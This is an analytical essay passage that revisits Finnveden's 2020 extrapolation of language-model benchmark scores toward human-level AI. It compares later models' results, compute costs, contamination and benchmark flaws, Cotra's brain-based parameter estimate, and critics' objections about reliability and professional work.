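Scores on other benchmarks vary more. Llama scores 95.3% on the harder ARC set but only 41.5% on NaturalQuestions, a factual quiz on which GPT-3 scored 29.9%. These reports also leave out translation, ANLI, word scrambling and the SAT analogies, so they lack the scores needed to compute Finnveden's eleven-category average.

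HellaSwag scores have barely risen in years. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists results for three generations of Llama models of about the same size, all tested with the same software. Their scores rose from 86.1% to 87.3% to 88.0%, while their training compute rose more than elevenfold.

### Compute and cost

Finnveden's lower threshold is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute. Llama 3.1 405B used an eighth of that threshold. The strongest closed models have probably passed the threshold since, but their developers don't publish the parameter and token counts needed to check. The upper thresholds, 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, are 800 to 8,000 times Llama's compute.

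*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, which cost roughly $5–6 million. That is about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, two and a half times what Finnveden assumed in 2020. At this price, reaching the lower threshold would cost about $500 million, and reaching the upper ones would cost $50 billion to $500 billion. DeepSeek saved money by doing much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, so not all of the improvement comes from cheaper hardware.

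Compute has also become a worse predictor of performance. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matches Llama on the four tests in the table with less than a tenth of the compute. Efficiency gains this large make it hard to test a curve based on 2020 methods.

Loss holds up better. DeepSeek measured the loss of four base models on the Pile, a public collection of text. It used bits per byte, a form of loss that can be compared between models that split text into different tokens.

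| Model | Loss (bits per byte) | HellaSwag | PIQA | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.542 | 89.2 | 85.9 | 41.5 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.548 | 88.9 | 84.7 | 40.0 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.606 | 87.1 | 83.9 | 38.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.638 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 33.2 | 88.3 |

On three of Finnveden's benchmarks, the models rank in the same order by score as by loss, as his method requires. The orders differ on another of his benchmarks, WinoGrande, where DeepSeek-V2 scores highest. They also differ on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that he did not use. The model with the worst loss comes second there, probably because the models were trained on different data.

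### Leaked questions and wrong answers

Meta searched Llama's training data for runs of eight tokens that also appear in the test questions. By this measure, 85% of HellaSwag was contaminated, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* estimates that the contamination raised the largest model's score by 14.3 points. It estimates a gain of 8.1 points on PIQA. On WinoGrande, Meta flagged only 6% of the questions and found no benefit.

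Taken at face value, the HellaSwag estimate would lower Llama's score to about 75%, which is hard to believe because it is less than GPT-3's. Meta chose the cut-off for each benchmark that gave the largest significant gain, which pushes the estimates up. The flagged questions may also be easier. About two thirds of HellaSwag comes from WikiHow, whose pages are likely to turn up in a web crawl. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that models do better on the WikiHow questions than on the rest.

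Their audit used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to annotate all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public test set, and human annotators checked a sample. It flagged 8.0% as having more than one correct ending and 1.1% as having the wrong ending marked as best. A perfect reader would score about 95% if they had to guess between two good endings on the first group and lost every question in the second. Taking that score as the maximum raises Llama's normalised score from 0.86 to 0.92, past the 90% mark.

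Other flaws make HellaSwag easier. In 85% of the questions, at least some of the wrong endings were utterly implausible, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question and left only the endings, about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got about 62% right without the question and 84% with it. Much of a high HellaSwag score therefore reflects an ability to spot badly written text, which the test isn't meant to measure.

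### Prompts and later training

How a developer runs a test can affect the score as much as several years of progress. Llama 3.1 405B scores 82.2% on WinoGrande in Meta's own test and 85.2% in DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.9% with five solved examples, while its successor V3.2, which is the same size, scores 78.9% with none. On TriviaQA, where both DeepSeek models had five examples, their scores are within half a point of each other.

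The question format can matter even more. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Trinity Large base model scores 65.4% on the harder ARC set with no examples. Meta reports 79.7% for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is much weaker than Trinity Large on general knowledge tests. Trinity Large also scores 90.1% on HellaSwag, more than any model in the table above, so its low ARC score is probably due to the test set-up.

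Most people now use models that have had further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training uses compute that 6ND leaves out, and its effect on the old benchmarks varies. In DeepSeek's tests, the assistant version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.6% on DROP, up from 89.0% for the base model, and Llama improved by a similar amount. Qwen2.5 72B's score fell from 80.6% to 76.7%.

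The data used to train base models has also changed. DeepSeek added records of AI agents at work to the later stages of V4's initial training, and one token in eight of V4.1-Flash's training data comes from material that combines text and images. A commenter on Finnveden's 2023 update had expected training on images to disturb the trend, because image tokens may teach a model less about language than the same number of text tokens.

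## From solved benchmarks to human-level AI

Finnveden did not think that near-optimal scores would be much direct evidence of human-level AI. None of the benchmarks stretches the limits of human ability or calls for a long-term plan, a deep understanding of a particular person or a new scientific idea. His best guess in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* was that a language model could beat them all and still be much worse than people at many important tasks. He added that we should prepare for the possibility that "some simple variation would be very capable".

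It is also hard to tell how difficult a benchmark is. People judge it by the reasoning they would use themselves, but models often answer the questions using statistical regularities that nobody had noticed. Finnveden would therefore not have been very impressed by a fine-tuned model that matched people on any one benchmark. He would have been much more impressed by a single model that matched them on almost all the benchmarks, with at most 100 examples of each. So few examples give a model little chance to learn a dataset's quirks, and success on so many benchmarks would suggest that it could learn other tasks in the same way, including some worth money.

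To connect the scores to human-level AI, he used a forecasting model from Cotra's draft report on AI timelines.

### Cotra's brain-based estimate

Cotra estimated how many parameters a neural network would need to match a person at a given task. The calculation takes the computation a human brain performs per second and multiplies it by ten, because artificial networks will probably be less efficient. It then converts the result into parameters using the ratio of computation to parameters in current networks. The median estimate is close to 10¹⁵ parameters, with an 80% interval from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸. The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which are its nearest equivalent to parameters.

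A scaling law then gives the number of samples needed to train a network of that size. The compute each sample requires depends on the task's horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. For GPT-3, the horizon is a single token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For a task such as learning how to learn, it might be several days of experience. Finnveden put that horizon at roughly 100,000 times GPT-3's, which is a loose figure, since 100,000 quarter-seconds is about seven hours rather than several days.

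His argument from benchmarks to human-level AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network needs about as many parameters to match people at long-horizon tasks as at short ones. Only the training takes longer.
2. A model with near-optimal benchmark scores is roughly at human level on tasks with a horizon of one token.
3. So the size at which the curves approach the maximum is an estimate of the size needed for human-level performance at any horizon.

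The curves approach the maximum at about 10¹⁵ parameters, close to Cotra's median. By Finnveden's formulas, training a model of that size would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. This is slightly above the five to six orders of magnitude in his compute forecast, which correspond to 130 to 480 trillion parameters, but the difference is small compared with an interval that spans more than six orders of magnitude.

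The width of that interval also makes the agreement weaker evidence for Cotra's estimate. Curves pointing to 10 trillion parameters, or to 100,000 trillion, would still have been compatible with the estimate. Finnveden claimed only that his extrapolations did not contradict it and were "some evidence for the median being roughly right".

The agreement covers model size but not training compute. If a one-token task takes 10³⁰ FLOP, a task with a horizon 100,000 times as long takes 10³⁵, which would cost about 400,000 trillion dollars at Finnveden's 2020 price. Reading his curves as a forecast of the compute needed for human-level AI leaves out the multiplication by horizon length.

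### Finnveden's doubts

Finnveden was unsure how to think about horizon length, or even whether it is a coherent and important variable. If it isn't, the first premise has no clear meaning and the benchmarks are no longer linked to long tasks.

Finnveden thought it would be too early to declare human-level performance on one-token tasks when models reached near-optimal scores on the 2020 versions of the benchmarks. The benchmarks cover only a small fraction of such tasks, and he expected their makers to keep filtering them for harder questions as models improved.

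The benchmarks also leave out images and sound. One could correct for this by estimating what fraction of the brain handles language and enlarging the model accordingly. If the fraction were a fifth, the full model would be five times as large. Finnveden doubted that this was fair, because a model that works only with language would still be very useful, and other systems could already turn images and audio into text fairly well. He thought it more relevant to compare the part of the brain that processes short stretches of language with the parts that handle planning, learning and scientific insight, but he had no idea which was larger.

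The benchmarks could also make human level look too far away. If researchers keep discarding tests that models pass, more and more of the remaining tests will be odd tasks that are hard for AI and rare in practice. Neural networks won't reach human level at everything simultaneously, so they may still fail at some tasks long after they have transformed society. Finnveden did not think this was a problem in 2020 but expected it to become one.

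Scaling up GPT-3 and showing it a few examples may also be a poor way to reach human level on short tasks. Finnveden thought that researchers who cared about this challenge might find a much better way within a few years. He concluded that near-optimal scores would come somewhat before human level on one-token tasks, because the tests are narrow. But he thought the possibility of a better method outweighed this, so the whole argument was slightly more likely to overestimate the number of parameters needed than to underestimate it.

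### How others used the estimate

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, summarised the post in February 2021. Its commentary called the closeness of the two parameter counts noteworthy, because one comes from benchmark scores and the other from the brain, and gave this as a reason to think that both were in the right range for human-like abilities. The summary describes the milestone as human-level performance on the benchmarks. This is a slightly lower bar than Finnveden's, because he extrapolated to scores near the maximum, which he usually set about 5% above the human score.

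In March 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, cited the result in a footnote to the essay "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" (an OOM is an order of magnitude). The footnote starts with an earlier estimate by Gwern Branwen. Branwen assumed that a model would have to halve GPT-3's loss, from 1.73 to 0.86, to predict text as well as people do, and used the compute trend from the GPT-3 paper:

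L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss takes 2.2 million times as much compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Branwen calculated that the largest AI projects would reach this amount around 2027 if they kept doubling their compute every 3.4 months, or in 2038 if developers waited until it cost $1 billion.

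Kokotajlo quotes Finnveden's criticism of this estimate. According to Finnveden, Branwen started from GPT-3's performance on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, and assumed that the loss on it would fall only as fast as the loss on ordinary text, when it was falling much faster. Finnveden added that Branwen had ignored the expected change of scaling law at about a trillion parameters, and that nobody had a source for the human score. Finnveden estimated that if progress continued as before, about 10²⁷ FLOP might bring models down to the error rate of paid online workers on the benchmarks most like next-word prediction. If progress slowed to the rate for ordinary text, LAMBADA would take about 10³⁰ FLOP.

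The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand only because they assume different rates of progress on one kind of test. Kokotajlo nevertheless took Finnveden's extrapolation to confirm a general impression that GPT models would reach human-level performance at about the size of the brain. This claim is stronger than Finnveden's because it omits the premises about horizon length and what the benchmarks measure.

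### The estimates move apart

In the comments on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden explained that the Chinchilla law of 2022 brings benchmark success sooner but raises the training compute in the brain-based estimate. That estimate fixes the number of parameters in advance, and under the law a model of a given size needs more data.

He quantified the second effect by changing two inputs in his copy of Cotra's forecasting model. Under the old settings, a model with a trillion parameters needed a median of about 160 billion data points. He raised this to the Chinchilla paper's recommendation of 21.2 trillion, more than 130 times as much. He also made data grow in proportion to parameters, instead of to parameters to the power 0.8. For a model a thousand times larger, this adds another factor of about four. The median compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, the 5th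 percentile by about 2 and the 95th by about 3.5.

Finnveden did not work out how the parameter count extrapolated from the benchmarks would change, but the formulas allow a rough estimate. His 10¹⁵-parameter model would train on about 185 trillion tokens, which gives a reducible loss of 0.045 on the Chinchilla scale. The model that reaches that loss with the least compute has about 5 trillion parameters and trains on 1,200 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It needs about 200 times fewer parameters and about 30 times less compute than his model. These figures extrapolate the Chinchilla formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, so only the rough size of the change is meaningful.

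On these figures, the two methods no longer agree on parameters. The benchmark estimate is more than two orders of magnitude below Cotra's median, though still inside the 80% interval, which again shows that the original match was a weak test. In compute, the methods now differ by about four orders of magnitude. One commenter had found the same gap with a cruder method and called the choice between the two approaches a huge crux. The commenter leaned away from the benchmark approach because it seemed to put success implausibly close, only about one order of magnitude away.

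### What a high score leaves out

A researcher in natural language processing (NLP) who had helped to build GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, also wrote a long reply to the original post. The researcher accepted that scores would keep rising but doubted that the scores had much to do with automation.

One of the researcher's objections was that a human-level score can mean the human annotators are unreliable. Annotators often disagree because a question is ambiguous or the instructions are vague, and with no business reason to settle on one interpretation, they choose different ones. A model that picks any plausible answer then looks as good as a person. The researcher called the highest informative score a "noise ceiling", above which a dataset cannot tell models apart. Fine-tuned models were already close to human level on SuperGLUE, and nobody thought they had transformed anything.

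The researcher preferred tests designed to find failures, for example by changing a question slightly or by having people search for questions that fool the model. Even ANLI, where GPT-3 did badly, was too easy by this standard, since its questions were written to fool other models. Finnveden agreed that beating people on every question anyone could devise would take much longer, but he didn't think that was the right target. Computers beat the best human chess players in the 1990s, but teams of people and computers continued to outplay computers alone, so a forecaster who waited for computers to be better in every situation would have been at least 20 years late.

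They also disagreed about how reliable a useful system has to be. Many workers have to explain their decisions and answer for them, and software built around a model can fail badly if the model is occasionally wrong. The researcher suspected that many tasks would become profitable to automate only very near the maximum score, where Finnveden's curves are least trustworthy. For other tasks, models might already be accurate enough, and the obstacles might be elsewhere. Customer service agents, for instance, work with confusing internal systems. A company that made those systems clear enough for an AI could often let customers use them directly through a website.

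Finnveden thought an error rate of 0.1 to 1% would be acceptable for many tasks, including all of his own examples. Someone who orders something cheap every day would get the wrong item about once a year. Translation software and spell checkers were useful despite being less than 99% reliable. He also guessed that 90% accuracy on most of the benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary use, because benchmark makers select difficult and ambiguous questions. For example, working out what "he" refers to is easier in a random sentence than in a Winograd puzzle.

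The researcher rejected this conversion because benchmark makers also select for ease of use and steady progress, and because five minutes of casual use had shown that models with high scores on an older inference test were broken. I think the researcher has the stronger argument. The Winograd example shows that one kind of question is easier in ordinary text, but a job also involves situations unlike any question in the benchmark.

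Both disputes reflect the worry that a benchmark is only a stand-in for the ability people care about. The researcher's example was the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with their grammar marked up. Models now make fewer errors on it than the annotators probably did, but learning to produce correct grammar trees did not give them a general understanding of language. Finnveden replied that few-shot tests are harder to game, since shortcuts that work across dozens of tasks after a few examples will probably work on other tasks too. The researcher countered that a few examples can't fully specify a task, and that people work out the rest from what they know about what the other person wants, while GPT-3 just produces the text it predicts is likely to follow.

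Finnveden agreed that GPT-3 scaled up by six orders of magnitude could not do the work of journalists, managers, accountants, engineers or programmers as competently as people. He also did not expect anyone to automate a job by describing it to a very powerful language model and adding ten examples. He made the more modest claim that learning that models would solve dozens of benchmarks in 2022 rather than 2032 should change one's view of how fast AI is progressing, even if no single benchmark corresponds to a job.

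### Professional work

Finnveden expected a model with near-optimal scores to be more than good enough for three kinds of work that Cotra had listed as short-horizon tasks: customer service and telemarketing; personal assistance, such as booking and scheduling; and research assistance, including finding papers, summarising them and writing routine code. None of his benchmarks tested coding, but he assumed it would improve in line with other language tasks. He acknowledged that introducing the technology could take years and that, with enough engineering, models no larger than GPT-3 could automate some of this work. Routine coding changed early, with the arrival of the coding assistant Copilot in 2021.

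*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, comes closer to his economic question than any test he used. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, with at least 30 tasks for each occupation. Experienced professionals based the tasks on work they had produced, and other experts judge whether a model's work or a person's is better. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 matched the human experts soon after the benchmark came out, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better.

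This goes well beyond the three kinds of work Finnveden thought such models would manage. Yet when Epoch AI reviewed the results, the economic effects of AI were still muted, and it concluded that *GDPval* had the same problem as most other benchmarks. The NLP researcher had predicted this outcome, and it occurred even on a test whose makers had taken great trouble to make it realistic. It also fits Finnveden's expectation that these models would not automate most of the economy, and his warning about slow adoption. On their own, the muted effects could mean either that AI is missing something important or that companies are slow to use it.

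Parity on *GDPval* doesn't settle the dispute about reliability, because comparing two pieces of work doesn't measure how often a model makes a serious mistake. The tolerable error rate also depends on the length of the job. Finnveden considered error rates of up to 1% acceptable. If mistakes are independent, a system that gets 1% of steps wrong completes a 20-step job without error only 82% of the time, while one that gets 0.1% wrong does so 98% of the time.

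The results on professional work are also relevant to horizon length. Preparing a report takes a person far longer than reading one token, and no developer could have paid for 100,000 times the training compute of a brain-sized language model. Either such tasks have a much shorter effective horizon than the time they take people, or models can transfer what they learn from short tasks to long ones. Either way, multiplying training compute by the length of the task would have made such work seem much further away than it was.

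None of this tests Finnveden's forecast directly, because current models are more than scaled-up GPT-3s. Most were trained partly with reinforcement learning, and many can use software tools and work through a problem at length before answering. When a reader asked in 2020 how a model trained on human writing could surpass the people who wrote it, Finnveden suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a GPT-like model to apply its abilities in ways that people wouldn't.
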